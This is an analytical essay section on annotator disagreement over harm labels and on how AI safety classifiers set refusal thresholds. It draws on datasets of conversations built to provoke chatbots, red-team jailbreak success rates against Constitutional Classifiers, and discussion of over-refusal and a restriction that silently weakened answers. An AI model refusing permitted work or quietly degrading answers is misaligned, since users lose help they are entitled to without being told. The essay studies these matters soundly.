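Annotators agree much less when researchers pick hard cases. In *Paved with True Intents*, Ferrao, Müller-Hof and colleagues (2026) wanted prompts where the user's intention is hard to judge, so they ran three classifiers over a public collection of prompts and kept those with an average predicted probability of harm between 0.35 and 0.65. (An appendix instead describes them as prompts that a strong guard model had misclassified.) Six university students then labelled each prompt as completely safe, uncertain safe, uncertain harmful or completely harmful. The guidelines left the two uncertain grades to the students' judgment.

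At least two students labelled 225 of the prompts. After the researchers merged the four grades into safe and harmful, kappa was 0.55. The original grades better show how wide the borderline zone is. In 23.9% of the comparisons between two students, both chose "completely harmful", and in 15.6% both chose "completely safe". So even though the prompts were chosen for their difficulty, both students considered the case clear and agreed about it in about 40% of comparisons. In the other 60%, at least one student was uncertain or the two were certain of opposite answers.

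These figures exclude some of the hardest prompts, because students could flag a prompt for removal if it was nonsensical, repeated or too ambiguous to label reliably. The researchers discarded 11.4% of the annotations, mostly for this reason. The *MHSafeEval* comparison has the same weakness, since it left out every item on which the expert gave a neutral verdict. Dropping such items makes the remaining labels cleaner but removes the cases most useful for studying borderline texts.

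Another option is to keep a label for borderline cases. For *SEA-SafeguardBench*, Tasawong, Ngui and colleagues (2025) compiled lists of things not to do in seven Southeast Asian countries and generated requests for content that encouraged doing them. Four annotators judged each request and reply as safe, sensitive or harmful. "Sensitive" meant that the text might upset some people without being harmful. Criticism of Thailand's royal family, for example, seemed safe to some annotators and unsafe to others. Annotators agreed strongly on the safe and harmful labels but notably less on "sensitive", which they often confused with the other two.

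About half of the requests were labeled "sensitive", from 37% in the Thai set to 70% in the Tamil set from Singapore. The researchers also used this label whenever no majority emerged, so these figures don't directly measure the width of the borderline zone. A request that all four people found mildly offensive has the same label as one that two considered harmless and two harmful.

The rest of the benchmark has no sensitive items. One part takes its prompts from existing English datasets that have only two labels. For another part, native speakers wrote a safe prompt and a harmful prompt on each subject. A benchmark built from such pairs has no borderline items because nobody was asked to write any.

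### Stable totals

Researchers sometimes defend their labels by showing that a second round of labelling produced similar totals. Chehbouni, Colaço Carr and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond the Safety Bundle*, audited a dataset that Anthropic had released for training models to be helpful and harmless. Crowdworkers had chosen the less harmful of two replies, and the auditors labelled a sample of the chosen replies as acceptable, unhelpful or harmful. To check their consistency, they labelled 400 conversations a second time.

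| Class | First labels | Second labels |
|---|---|---|
| Unhelpful | 184 | 183 |
| Harmful | 162 | 170 |
| Acceptable | 54 | 60 |

The second column adds up to 413 instead of 400, so it must contain an error, but the totals are clearly close. Kappa was only 0.50, which implies raw agreement of about 70%, since chance agreement with these totals is about 39%. Roughly 120 of the 400 conversations therefore changed class, but no total moved by more than eight because most of the changes cancelled out.

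Chehbouni and colleagues take the stable totals as a sign of reliability, which is reasonable if the goal is only to measure how much of the dataset is harmful. But a specification has to classify individual texts, so the 120 changes matter more there. The same pattern appears in the prompts that Ferrao and colleagues relabelled, where 15.2% went from safe to harmful and 12.3% from harmful to safe. More than a quarter changed label, while the harmful share rose by only about three percentage points.

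Some of the 120 conversations may not be borderline cases of harm. In one example, a model avoided a crude question by saying that it still didn't understand. One annotator called the reply harmful and another called it unhelpful, but it could easily have been both. A yes-or-no question about harm alone would have avoided this kind of disagreement.

### Medical text

Recent medical studies report higher agreement, at least when the annotators have detailed rules. Jamil and Schmitt (2026), in *TAF-MED*, tested eight models on 500 scripted conversations. In each one, a user describes a serious condition, announces a plan to treat it without a doctor and asks for medication, then asks two follow-up questions. There were three labels for the models' responses:

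- "Safe" responses do nothing practical to advance the plan.
- "Leaky" responses disclose relevant information about medication but stop short of recommending a treatment, giving a dose or helping the user obtain the drug.
- "Unsafe" responses do at least one of those things.

Two physicians independently labelled 1,200 responses and agreed on 92.2% of them, with a kappa of 0.858. They disagreed about 94 responses, and in 69 of these at least one physician had chosen "leaky", the class between safe and unsafe. Adding this class had replaced one unclear boundary with two. After discussion, only 48 responses kept the label, so the class was small but involved in most of the disagreements.

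An automated judge in the study labelled all 4,000 conversations and found an unsafe response in 71.6% of them. Counting responses in the middle category, "leaky", as unsafe raised the figure to 78.7%, so a company that adopted this stricter line would have to change or withhold text in another 7% of conversations. This estimate is rough because the judge was poor at recognising leaky responses. Among the responses that physicians had also checked, it labelled 72 as leaky and was right about 35 of them.

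The borderline zone also widened as the conversations went on. The judge labeled 0.8% of first responses as leaky, compared with 7.4% of second responses and 8.7% of third responses. Testing only opening questions would have missed most of the leaky responses.

Other medical studies suggest that agreement depends heavily on what annotators have to decide. In *When Patients Cut In* (2026), a study of how clinical chatbots handle interruptions, two annotators agreed on all 60 trials for one type of verdict and on 55 for another (kappa 0.831). The five disagreements were mostly about how strictly to apply the escalation criteria.

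In *Safety and accuracy diverge across deployment conditions in clinical large language models* (2026), two radiologists labelled 865 answer options from multiple-choice questions. They agreed on whether an option was unsafe in 79.4% of cases, but on whether it was high-risk in only 59.8%. The differences were systematic, with one radiologist using a more inclusive threshold for both labels.

The formula for three annotators assumed that people decide independently on each item, so systematic differences need another calculation. If one chemist always puts the line at text 4 and another always at text 7, they will disagree about texts 4, 5 and 6 every time. Their raw agreement on the aspirin series is then 8 out of 11, or 73%, although neither slips or hesitates. If both lines are acceptable, the borderline zone is at least as wide as the gap between them. By the same reasoning, if both radiologists'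 thresholds were acceptable and neither radiologist slipped, at least 40% of the answer options were borderline cases of "high-risk".

None of these studies reports agreement on chemistry texts separately, so the medical results are only a loose guide to agreement on "synthesis route", especially since it may be easier to judge how much practical detail a procedure gives than how much risk it poses to a patient.

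### A hundred raters per conversation

The most useful data for measuring the zone's width come from *DICES Dataset* (Aroyo, Taylor and colleagues, 2023), which used far more raters per item. It reports ratings of 1,340 conversations in which people tried to provoke a chatbot into an undesirable answer. People in India and the United States gave 990 of the conversations 60 to 70 ratings each. A separate group of 123 Americans rated all of the other 350. The researchers removed 19 of this group for poor work, such as answering suspiciously fast or giving every conversation the same label, which left 104 ratings for each of these conversations.

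Raters answered questions about harmful content, unfair bias, misinformation, political affiliation and other policy violations. A person's overall rating of a conversation was "unsafe" if they answered "yes" to any question, and "unsure" if they had no "yes" but at least one "unsure". Of the 36,400 overall ratings for the 350 conversations, just over 60% were safe, 33% unsafe and 6% unsure.

These percentages are compatible with almost any width. The share of "unsafe" ratings would be 33% if all raters agreed that the same third of the conversations was unsafe, leaving none borderline, or if a third of the raters judged each conversation unsafe, leaving all 350 contested. Aroyo and colleagues report a high level of disagreement, which rules out the first possibility. Finding the width requires calculating the share of "unsafe" ratings for each conversation, which is possible because the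 published data include every rater's answers.

With 104 raters, a conversation that divides the population evenly will usually get between 40% and 60% "unsafe" ratings, so it is easy to distinguish from one with three or four careless dissenters. An analyst could then count the conversations with shares between, say, 20% and 80%. Those limits are a choice about where the zone ends, so the analyst should also report counts for other limits.

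The overall rating would probably make the zone look too wide for any single harm category. A person who wrongly answered "yes" to each of the 16 safety questions 2% of the time would call about 28% of safe conversations unsafe (1 − 0.98¹⁶), if the mistakes were independent. Two people can also agree that a conversation is unsafe for unrelated reasons. An author interested in medical advice would learn more from the answers to the relevant question alone.

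Safety specialists also judged the 350 conversations and disagreed with the majority of the raters on 34% of them. The expert said unsafe and the majority said safe in 30% of the conversations, while the reverse happened in only 4%. Random slips would not normally be so one-sided, so the experts were probably using a stricter standard. In a separate rating of how harmful the conversations were, about a fifth were rated "debatable". That share is a more direct estimate of the borderline zone's width than any kappa, although it reflects the opinions of a few specialists about conversations designed to cause trouble.

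### A study that would measure the width

The published agreement figures vary largely because the researchers chose such different items.

| Source | How the items were chosen | Agreement |
|---|---|---|
| Vidgen and colleagues | Responses to prompts that are clearly dangerous | 92% unanimous, kappa 0.83 |
| Ferrao and colleagues | Prompts that classifiers were unsure about | kappa 0.55 |
| Tasawong and colleagues | Requests that touch on local taboos | weak on the "sensitive" label |
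| Chehbouni and colleagues | Replies that crowdworkers judged the less harmful of two | kappa 0.50 |
| Jamil and Schmitt | Replies to seriously ill users who plan to treat themselves | 92.2%, kappa 0.858 |
| Aroyo and colleagues | Conversations meant to provoke a chatbot | expert and majority differ on 34% |

None of these samples represents ordinary use, which determines the downside of a strict line. He et al. used real chat logs to study constitutional rules, but their judges were language models. A better study would start with a random sample of a chatbot's actual replies. Since very few would concern synthesis routes, the researchers could use a classifier to divide the replies into bands, sample from every band and weight the results by each band's share of traffic.

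Suppose chemists examine 500 replies from each of three bands.

| Classifier score | Share of traffic | Borderline share in the sample | Contribution to the total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Below 0.35 | 97% | 0.2% | 0.19% |
| 0.35 to 0.65 | 1% | 50% | 0.50% |
| Above 0.65 | 2% | 5% | 0.10% |

The borderline zone then covers about 0.8% of traffic, whereas a study of the middle band alone would have reported 50%. The estimate for the lowest band is based on a single borderline reply out of 500, and finding one more would raise the total to almost 1%. The researchers should therefore take a larger sample from that band, even though nearly all its replies are clear.

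Each reply also needs many raters. If 30 chemists labelled all 1,500 replies, they would produce 45,000 labels. The median time per label was 57 seconds in the study by Ferrao and colleagues, where annotators also had to describe the user's intent. At that rate, the labelling would take about 700 hours. It would take less time to have three chemists label everything and send the replies they disagree on to the rest of the panel. The panel should also see a random selection of the replies on which the three agree, because three people will agree by chance on a quarter of the replies that divide chemists evenly and on about half of those that divide them 80–20.

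Some chemists should label the same replies again a few weeks later, without seeing their earlier answers. If each chemist draws a consistent line and they differ only in where they draw it, their labels won't change. If they make random mistakes 2.9% of the time, they will contradict themselves on 5.6% of replies, scattered across the whole sample. They will also contradict themselves on 5.6% if 11% of replies are borderline and everyone labels those effectively at random, but the contradictions will then recur on the same replies. The researchers therefore have to record which labels changed as well as how many.

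A study's instructions should match its purpose. To measure how vague the ordinary term "synthesis route" is, researchers should give chemists the term and little else. If they want to know how much vagueness a policy leaves, they should give the chemists that policy. In both cases, researchers should include a "borderline" option on the form and keep those answers in the analysis.

A company would also have to repeat the study after it changed its model, because training for helpfulness can make more of the model's replies borderline.

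## What annotators' disagreement consists of

If half of a panel of chemists call text 5 a synthesis route and half do not, the term may be vague and both answers acceptable. But some of the chemists may instead have misread the form, and clearer instructions would then remove the split. Split labels are evidence about sharpenings, degrees or probabilities only if mistakes did not cause the split.

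### Mistakes, wording and values

*Understanding Annotator Safety Policy with Interpretability* (Oesterling, Ren and colleagues, 2026) names three sources of disagreement among people who label text for safety. An operational failure is a mistake in doing the task, such as judging the user's question when the instructions asked about the chatbot's reply. Policy ambiguity is wording that leaves room for interpretation, such as a ban on "offensive language" that leaves unclear whether a teacher may quote it. Value pluralism means that annotators hold different views about what is harmful. A majority vote treats all three alike, but mistakes call for better training, unclear wording calls for a clearer policy, and differing values call for deliberation about whose view should count.

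This scheme has no separate category for vagueness. Suppose the chemists understand the form, agree that a synthesis route is a description of how to make a compound, and agree that students should be free to read about aspirin. They can still disagree about text 5. The developer could end the disagreement by adding "a full list of ingredients counts" to the policy. The new sentence would stipulate a meaning where the policy had no settled one, even though it looks like a clarification.

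Values can also affect where people draw the line within the borderline zone. A chemist who worries about misuse may favour a line at text 4, and one who teaches may favour text 7. Neither is misusing the term. "Disagreement" may even be the wrong word here. *The 'Problem' of Human Label Variation* (2022) prefers "variation", because "disagreement" implies that the views cannot all hold. But if the two chemists argued about text 10, vagueness could not be the reason, because text 10 is a synthesis route wherever the line goes. They would have to be arguing about whether to ban it.

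### Learning an annotator's rule from the labels

Asking annotators for their reasons is expensive, and people often cannot report accurately how they reached a decision. Oesterling and colleagues inferred each annotator's rule from the labels alone, using what they call an annotator policy model. They had the language model GPT-4o list the safety-relevant words and phrases in BeaverTails, a public collection of prompts and chatbot replies, then merged these into 483 concepts, such as "ammunition". A program marked which concepts occurred in each text, about ten on average, and a simple model learned which of them led a particular annotator to answer "unsafe".

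The simple model takes one of two forms. One gives each concept a weight and labels a text "unsafe" if the total is high enough. The other is a list of rules, each specifying a combination of concepts that is enough to label a text "unsafe". In both, a concept can only count towards "unsafe", so the model cannot learn that mentioning food makes a text safer.

The first tests used five language models as annotators. Each pair disagreed on 10% to 20% of the BeaverTails items. The paper's abstract reports accuracy above 80% for the policy models, but the detailed results for these five annotators range from 71% to 83%. The lists of rules also missed 22% to 53% of the texts that the annotators had called unsafe. A policy model therefore often predicted its annotator's labels less accurately than another annotator's labels would have, and a small difference between two policy models may be a fitting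 error.

The method did recover a large difference that the researchers had planted. They told GPT-4o to treat weapons as safe when labelling as "Alice" and drugs as safe when labelling as "Bob". The concepts unique to Alice's policy model all concerned drugs, and those unique to Bob's all concerned weapons. In another test, GPT-4o edited unsafe texts to remove the concepts behind a policy model's verdict. The annotator and the policy model then agreed on most of the edited texts, although some edits only added a disclaimer.

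Two chemists who draw the line one text apart, at texts 5 and 6, differ far less than Alice and Bob. The policy model also records only whether a concept is present. If its list includes "chemical ingredients" but nothing about the order of work, it records texts 5 and 6 identically and cannot represent a line between them. A finer list would solve this only if somebody already knew which details mattered.

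### Misread instructions and group differences

Oesterling and colleagues then turned to people, using the 350 DICES conversations with over a hundred raters each. They compared each rater's policy model with one trained on the safety experts' labels and found three kinds of divergence:

- Some raters answered "unsafe" whenever the user behaved badly, even if the chatbot replied safely. The task was to judge the reply, so this was a mistake.
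- Some objected when the chatbot changed the subject instead of refusing or correcting the user.
- Some objected to follow-up questions, which can keep a harmful conversation going.

The researchers attribute the last two to the policy, which did not specify whether changing the subject was good enough or how to treat a follow-up question. They describe the data as including all 123 raters. The dataset's creators had removed 19 of them for poor work, and if the researchers' analysis kept those 19, it may overstate how common the mistakes were.

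Oesterling and colleagues also trained a policy model on each demographic group's majority labels. The model for millennials had a rule that the model for older raters lacked. It picked out a conversation in which the user argued that the Earth is flat and the chatbot kindly changed the subject. Millennials called the reply unsafe. College-educated raters called it unsafe when a chatbot suggested tea for a cough, while raters with a high school education or less called it safe. Most groups had rules that identified conversations they considered unsafe and the overall majority considered safe. They do not claim that belonging to a group causes any of these judgments.

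Oesterling and colleagues present the tea example as a difference in safety priorities, but "drink tea for that cough" is also a borderline case of medical advice, much like M2. The two groups might care equally about safety but draw the boundary of "medical advice" in different places. The labels fit both explanations, and Oesterling and colleagues acknowledge that their method shows what annotators disagree on "but not why".

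### Inviting opinions or imposing one reading

The amount of disagreement also depends on what the instructions ask for. *Two Contrasting Data Annotation Paradigms for Subjective NLP Tasks* (Röttger, Vidgen and colleagues, 2021) distinguishes two approaches. Descriptive instructions invite annotators to give their own views, so the labels work like survey responses. Prescriptive instructions ask them to apply one view, set out in guidelines, even if they disagree with it. Disagreement under descriptive instructions may be what the researcher wants to measure, whereas under prescriptive instructions it means that somebody misapplied the guidelines or that the guidelines were inadequate.

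In their experiment, three groups of 20 people labelled the same 200 Twitter posts as hateful or not.

| Instructions | Average agreement | Fleiss' kappa |
|---|---|---|
| "Do you personally feel this post is hateful?" | 73.9% | 0.20 |
| Does it meet the criteria for hate speech? (short definition) | 72.5% | 0.15 |
| The same question, with detailed guidelines | 93.7% | 0.78 |

People who received the short definition disagreed about much the same posts as those who gave their own opinions, which suggests that annotators fall back on their own views when they have little guidance.

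The high agreement in the last group does not show that "hateful" has a sharp boundary. If chemists' own lines are spread evenly over texts 4 to 7, two chemists will agree on 89% of the aspirin texts on average. Suppose one company then tells its chemists to start the category at text 5, and another tells its chemists to start at text 6. Agreement within each company rises to 100%, but the companies give text 5 opposite labels. This agreement shows that the chemists can follow a line, which they could do equally well if the line were badly placed.

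*Mitigating Biases to Embrace Diversity* (2024) found that written criteria made annotators agree more with one another on 400 tweets from the corpus that Röttger and colleagues used. But agreement between labels made with the criteria and labels made without them was even lower than agreement among the labels made without them. The criteria had apparently changed what people were labelling as well as making them more careful.

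Descriptive labels are better evidence about the ordinary term, but using them requires some way to separate vagueness from the other reasons people differ.

### The same person, asked twice

Asking the same person again helps, because their background and education will hardly have changed in a month. In *Natural categories*, McCloskey and Glucksberg (1978) asked 30 students whether each of 540 items belonged to an everyday category, then asked them again a month later. The students agreed with one another, and with their own earlier answers, that a chair is furniture and a cucumber is not. They disagreed about bookends and often changed their minds. Verheyen, White and Égré (2019), in *Revealing Criterial Vagueness in Inconsistencies*, report that 17% of answers went against the majority and 12% changed between sessions. Hampton reanalysed the data in *Similarity-based categorization and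 fuzziness of natural categories* and found that the probability of a "yes" mostly followed a threshold curve, rising as items became more typical of the category.

Verheyen and colleagues ran a similar study with 60 students to find out what changes between a student's first and second answers. A student might keep the same criterion for "sport", such as physical effort, but require more of it the second time, or might switch from effort to competition, which favours chess over hiking. The researchers distinguished these two kinds of change with a statistical model from *A Mixture Approach to Vagueness and Ambiguity* (Verheyen and Storms, 2013). The model relies on people's answers being roughly nested when they share a criterion, but not when they use different ones, such as steps and quantities.

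About 73% of the students switched criterion for at least one of six categories, but the researchers had chosen categories already known to divide people in this way. Within any one category, only 12% to 28% of the students who changed an answer had switched criterion. The others had presumably moved their cut-off or wavered near it.

Students might also waver because they don't know enough about the items. Hampton, Aina and colleagues (2012), in *The Rumsfeld Effect*, tested this by giving 16 students the options "true" and "false" and another 16 a third option for anything they weren't completely sure about. Both groups answered the same questions again a week later. On general knowledge, the third option raised consistency from 82% to 90%, because students could set aside facts they knew they didn't know. On category membership, it made no difference (82% and 81%). Deciding what was *definitely*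 a fruit was just as unstable as deciding what was a fruit, as one would expect if the borderline zone has no sharp edge. A "borderline" option on a labelling form is still useful, but it won't make the other labels stable.

### Repeated labels for hateful and offensive text

People who label harmful language change their answers even more often. In *Temporal and Second Language Influence on Intra-Annotator Agreement and Stability* (Abercrombie, Hovy and Prabhakaran, 2023), 22 people labelled 96 texts as hateful or not, then labelled them again at least two weeks later. They repeated 74.5% of their own labels, and pairs of people agreed on 64.2%. Half of the texts reappeared in another language, English or German, but this did not reduce consistency. In *Consistency is Key* (Abercrombie, Dinkar and colleagues, 2023), 16 people twice labelled offensive-language posts that had divided earlier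 annotators. They repeated 74.4% of their own labels, and pairs of people agreed on 68.3%.

These figures allow a rough estimate of how much of the disagreement comes from lasting differences between people. The estimate assumes that each person has a fixed probability of calling a given text hateful and answers independently each time. Two people will then disagree as often as one person changes their answer, plus an amount for lasting differences between people. In the hate speech study, two people disagreed 35.8% of the time and one person changed their answer 25.5% of the time, so this inconsistency would account for about 71% of the disagreement. For the offensive posts, the figure is 81%. If people remembered some of their first answers, the true share is higher.

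Wavering also limits what an annotator policy model can learn, because the model represents each person as a fixed rule. On the same assumption, if someone repeats 74.5% of their labels, no fixed rule can match more than 85% of their labels.

Annotators change their labels when they are tired or inattentive as well as when a case is borderline. In the hate speech study, the most consistent person repeated 91.6% of their labels and the least consistent only 20%, which is fewer than random guessing would normally produce. That person had passed every attention check, so their cut-off may have shifted greatly between sessions. Abercrombie and colleagues mention an earlier project on abusive language in which closely supervised experts agreed with their own earlier labels at a kappa of 0.89, compared with 0.49 in the hate speech study. Better working conditions can apparently remove much of the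 inconsistency, although the experts may also have learned a shared standard.

Even someone who knows the categories well may apply them inconsistently. *Boundaries Agree, Labels Do Not* (Shvets, 2026) reports on an expert who designed seven labels for events in stories and applied them three times to each of three Sumerian myths, with gaps of five weeks to ten months. Kappa between the expert's own labels was only 0.17 to 0.29. In two of the myths, the expert often began a label one passage earlier or later than before. Three families of language models repeated their labels more reliably (0.50 to 0.85), though with almost no time between runs. One expert labeling myths is weak evidence about harm labels, but a company that replaced its annotators with a model might get more consistent labels even if the category remained just as vague.

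### What the patterns mean for the five positions

Stable differences between people and wavering within one person create different problems for the author of a specification.

| Position | People are consistent but differ | The same person wavers |
|---|---|---|
| Stipulate a line | Annotators can already hold to a line, so they can probably learn a new one | The line must depend on features that are easy to check, or its application will waver too |
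| Require safety on every reading | Each person's line is a candidate sharpening | People have no single line to report, so the list must cover the range over which they waver |
| Use degrees of truth | Little direct support, since nobody treats the text as an in-between case | Fits the idea of an in-between case, but the rate of "yes" answers need not equal the degree |
| Use probabilities | The share of people with each line can serve as its weight | Weights from a single session may not last, so the author needs repeated labels |
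| Interpret case by case | The result depends on who decides | The result also depends on when, so reviewers need a record of earlier decisions |

A rater can apply a line consistently even if the line is not an acceptable one. The DICES raters who judged the user instead of the chatbot could have given the same mistaken ratings a month later. Adding their rule to the list of sharpenings would forbid harmless replies because of a misread instruction.

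### An experiment to separate the sources

Abercrombie and colleagues hoped to infer the source of disagreement from how often annotators agreed with themselves and with each other. Disagreement between annotators would indicate differing views if each was consistent, and ambiguity or difficulty if they were not. To check this, two researchers read the texts and classified each one as subjective, ambiguous or straightforward. Their own agreement was low for the offensive posts (kappa 0.26), and their classifications did not explain the annotators' agreement figures across the study's four labelling tasks. Varying one possible cause at a time would be more reliable.

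Chemists could label a series of texts like the aspirin series, but about an invented compound. They could also label some texts that have steps but no quantities and some that have quantities but no steps.

1. To detect mistakes, the researchers include clear cases and conversations in which a user asks for a procedure and the chatbot refuses. Anyone who labels the refusal a synthesis route has judged the wrong part.
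2. To test the wording, they give half of the chemists only the term. They tell the other half which feature matters, such as how much of the work a beginner could do from the text, but not how much is enough. If different criteria caused the disagreement, the second half will agree more.
3. To test the influence of values, they tell some chemists that the compound is a harmless flavouring and others that it is a controlled drug. The procedure is identical, so an earlier line for the drug would mean that concern about harm affects the label. A separate question about whether a chatbot should release the text lets chemists express that concern directly.
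4. To look for vagueness, they repeat the task a month later and show each chemist several explanations for both labels, including the chemist's own. *VariErr NLI* (2024) uses a second round of this kind to separate errors from plausible variation. A chemist who now rejects their own explanation probably made a mistake, while one who accepts explanations for both labels is treating the text as borderline.

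Another group receives an exact rule, that a full list of ingredients counts, and its disagreements are used to estimate how many come from ordinary slips. Suppose pairs in this group differ on text 5 4% of the time, while pairs of chemists who passed the checks, received the same criterion and read the same description of the compound differ 40% of the time. Suppose also that most of these chemists accept explanations for both labels. Slips would then explain about a tenth of the chemists' disagreement, and vagueness would be the best explanation for most of the rest. An epistemicist could still say that there is a sharp boundary and the chemists don't know where it is, but no amount of training would help them find it.

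## Where to set the threshold and what the guarantee then says

Even if a company knows exactly why its chemists disagree about text 5, it still has to send or withhold the text. With a stipulated line or the every-reading rule, the verdict follows directly. If the company uses probabilities, it also needs a threshold, the score at or above which it treats a text as a synthesis route.

### Deriving the threshold from two costs

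Let p be the probability that a text belongs to the category. Let c(block) be the cost of withholding a text that does not belong, and c(miss) the cost of releasing one that does. Withholding is a mistake with probability 1 − p, so its expected cost is (1 − p) · c(block). The expected cost of releasing is p · c(miss). Withholding is cheaper when p · c(miss) is greater than (1 − p) · c(block), which rearranges to

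p > c(block) / (c(block) + c(miss)).

The threshold depends only on the ratio of the two losses. With the four sharpenings weighted equally, texts 4, 5 and 6 have probabilities of 0.25, 0.5 and 0.75.

| Cost of a miss, relative to a wrongful block | Threshold | Aspirin texts withheld |
|---|---|---|
| Half | 0.67 | 6 to 10 |
| Twice | 0.33 | 5 to 10 |
| Nine times | 0.1 | 4 to 10 |
| 99 times | 0.01 | 4 to 10 |

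Once the ratio exceeds 3, the threshold is below 0.25 and the rule withholds every text that is a synthesis route on at least one sharpening, just as the every-reading rule does. If the line at text 4 had a weight of only 1%, the ratio would have to exceed 99 to give the same result. Following the every-reading rule therefore amounts to treating a miss as far worse than a wrongful block, which is easier to defend for a nerve agent than for aspirin.

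A trained classifier complicates this because it rarely gives any text a probability of exactly 0. If it gives "aspirin is a drug" a probability of 0.002, that sentence would be withheld at any ratio above 499, but the every-reading rule would still release it.

A miss is also harder to define when a text is borderline. In the earlier example of the damaged log, releasing the reply does more harm if it was text 7 than if it was text 3. But a student who reads text 4 learns the same thing whichever chemist is right about the term. For text 4, c(miss) therefore has to measure how bad it is to release a text that someone with authority over the policy, such as an auditor, later judges forbidden. An author who can estimate the harm and benefit of text 4 directly can compare them without using p.

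### Degrees of truth and severity scores

The derivation multiplies the loss from each mistake by its probability. A degree of truth of 0.25 for text 4 does not mean that there is a 25% chance of a mistake, so the formula does not follow. An author could recover the formula by assuming that the harm of releasing a text is proportional to its degree of membership. But if a partial procedure is of little use, harm might instead grow with the square of the degree. With a ratio of 9, the loss from releasing text 4 would then be 0.25² × 9 = 0.56 and the loss from withholding it 0.75, so the author should release it, although the original formula implies withholding it.

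Severity scores belong in c(miss), not in p, because a text that plainly belongs to a category may do little harm. A company that has only such scores could have reviewers apply the policy to 100 texts that scored 5 out of 10. If they find that 30 are forbidden, p for that score is 0.3.

A classifier's own probabilities need the same check. Three quarters of chemists would say that text 4 is not a synthesis route, so majority labels put it outside the category. An accurate classifier trained on those labels will give it a score close to 0, and a filter with a threshold as low as 0.1 would then release it.

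### Costs that depend on the model and the user

Anthropic considered these costs when it set the boundary for its Claude Fable 5 model, but it did not publish a formula. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) reports that the company launched the model with almost all biology queries blocked because misuse could be catastrophic. The blocked queries included a "safety margin" of content that was very likely harmless. In August, Anthropic rewrote the classifier's constitution and retrained the classifier, which cut blocked biology requests by about 85% in the company's tests.

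A more lenient threshold alone could have produced the same reduction, but it would also have let more harmful requests through. Anthropic says the new classifier is better at distinguishing harmless requests from risky ones and still generally catches the risky ones. The announcement doesn't include a miss rate, so it is unclear how much of the reduction came from better discrimination and how much from a more lenient threshold.

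For cybersecurity, Anthropic chose a wider safety margin when it released Fable 5.1, because the new model was more capable. The classifiers still raise fewer false alarms than they did at Fable 5's launch, and Axios' *Anthropic releases new models, cost structures and safeguards* (2026) reports that some users could see roughly 60% fewer cybersecurity interventions per session. But Fable 5.1's classifiers are more likely to intervene than the ones on Opus 5, a less capable model. The same request can be acceptable for Opus 5 and not for Fable 5.1, because a harmful request that the classifiers miss could do more damage with the stronger model.

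How bad each error is also depends on who is asking. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) describes two versions of one underlying model. Fable has strong safeguards and is open to everyone, while organisations doing beneficial work in biomedicine or cybersecurity can apply for access to Mythos. A company could treat aspirin the same way, with a ratio of 2 for verified chemistry teachers and 9 for everyone else. The teachers would then receive text 4.

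### A middle band

Two thresholds allow a third response. The company releases texts below the lower one, withholds texts above the upper one and sends the rest to a reviewer. If a reviewer costs c(review) and always finds the right answer, review is the cheapest option when p lies between

c(review) / c(miss) and 1 − c(review) / c(block).

Suppose a wrongful block costs 1, a miss costs 2 and a review costs 0.2. The band runs from 0.1 to 0.8, and texts 4, 5 and 6 all go to review. If a review costs 0.4, the band shrinks to 0.2–0.6 and the company withholds text 6 without review. If a review costs two thirds or more, it is never worthwhile.

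The assumption that the reviewer finds the right answer is reasonable for a text in Finnish, which needs only a translator. Text 5 has no right answer, so the reviewer has to make a decision. Paying for a new decision on every similar reply would be wasteful, so the company could record the first one and apply it to later replies.

Reviewing everything in the band can be expensive. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) describes the successor to Anthropic's first Constitutional Classifiers. In the new system, a first classifier that uses little compute checks all traffic and passes suspicious exchanges to a more accurate one. In a month-long trial on live traffic, the first classifier passed on about 5.5% of exchanges, and the whole system marked 0.05% for refusal. The table shows how much human review a chatbot that sends a million replies a day would need,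 at the 57 seconds per label that annotators needed in Ferrao and colleagues' study. The 0.8% is the borderline share from the invented traffic study.

| Share of replies reviewed | Replies per day | Hours of work | Reviewers on eight-hour shifts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5.5% | 55,000 | 871 | 109 |
| 0.8% | 8,000 | 127 | 16 |
| 0.05% | 500 | 8 | 1 |

This is why the second look is usually automatic. According to *Exstill* (2026), OpenAI similarly uses small, fast classifiers to select what a slower "Safety Reasoner" assesses.

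The system could also ask the user a question, which helps if the doubt is about what the user wants. But asking "Are you a student?" would not settle whether text 5 is a synthesis route. A model that sends the less detailed text 3 instead does not have to classify text 5.

Anthropic's fallback works roughly this way, passing a blocked request to a less capable model. *Claude’s Benchmark Problems* gives some idea of how much this lowers performance. On a test of practical tasks called Agents' Last Exam, Fable 5 passed 22.8% of the tasks it handled itself. The pass rate was 17.6% on those that its safeguards diverted to Opus 4.8. Opus 4.8 passed 15.8% of tasks when tested on its own, so the diverted tasks were probably not unusually hard.

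Users should know when an answer is incomplete. Fable 5 notified users when it redirected a biology or cybersecurity request, but Fortune (2026) reports that another restriction weakened answers without notice. Anthropic expected this second restriction to affect about 0.03% of traffic. Critics objected that a tool should either do what the user asks or tell the user that it won't. A student told that text 3 leaves out details can look them up in a textbook, but one who takes it for the full answer has no reason to.

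### Measured refusal rates and compute costs

The first Constitutional Classifiers reduced the success rate of attempts to get around Claude's safeguards from 86% to 4.4%, according to Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers*. They also raised compute costs by 23.7% and the refusal rate by 0.38 percentage points, or 3,800 extra refusals per million replies. Sharma and colleagues had already improved on a prototype that refused far too much.

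Cunningham and colleagues compared a rebuilt version of that system with three newer ones. They counted how often paid testers found a serious weakness.

| System | Relative compute cost | Serious weaknesses per 1,000 attempts | Share of live traffic refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| First generation, rebuilt | 100% | 0.0187 | 0.073% |
| One classifier that reads the whole exchange | 150% | 0.0089 | 0.038% |
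| Two stages | 27.8% | 0.0088 | 0.036% |
| Final version | 3.5% | 0.0051 | 0.050% |

Anthropic describes the change in refusals from 0.38% to 0.05% as an 87% drop. Compared with the rebuilt first generation, the drop is about a third, so much of the improvement must come from something other than the new design, perhaps from where the researchers set the thresholds. The final version's security figure is uncertain because it reflects one weakness found in about 198,000 attempts. A second weakness would have doubled the rate to 0.0101 per thousand attempts, which is worse than the two-stage system's rate.

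In most tests, the researchers adjusted the classifier until it refused 0.1% of the conversations in WildChat, then measured how many attacks it missed. For the first stage of the two-stage system, they instead set the threshold low enough to flag the vast majority of known attacks. They did not derive these thresholds from a judgment of how bad a miss is compared with a wrongful block, but a limit on refusals still implies one. If the resulting threshold corresponds to a probability of 0.02, the company is acting as though a miss were 49 times as bad as a wrongful block.

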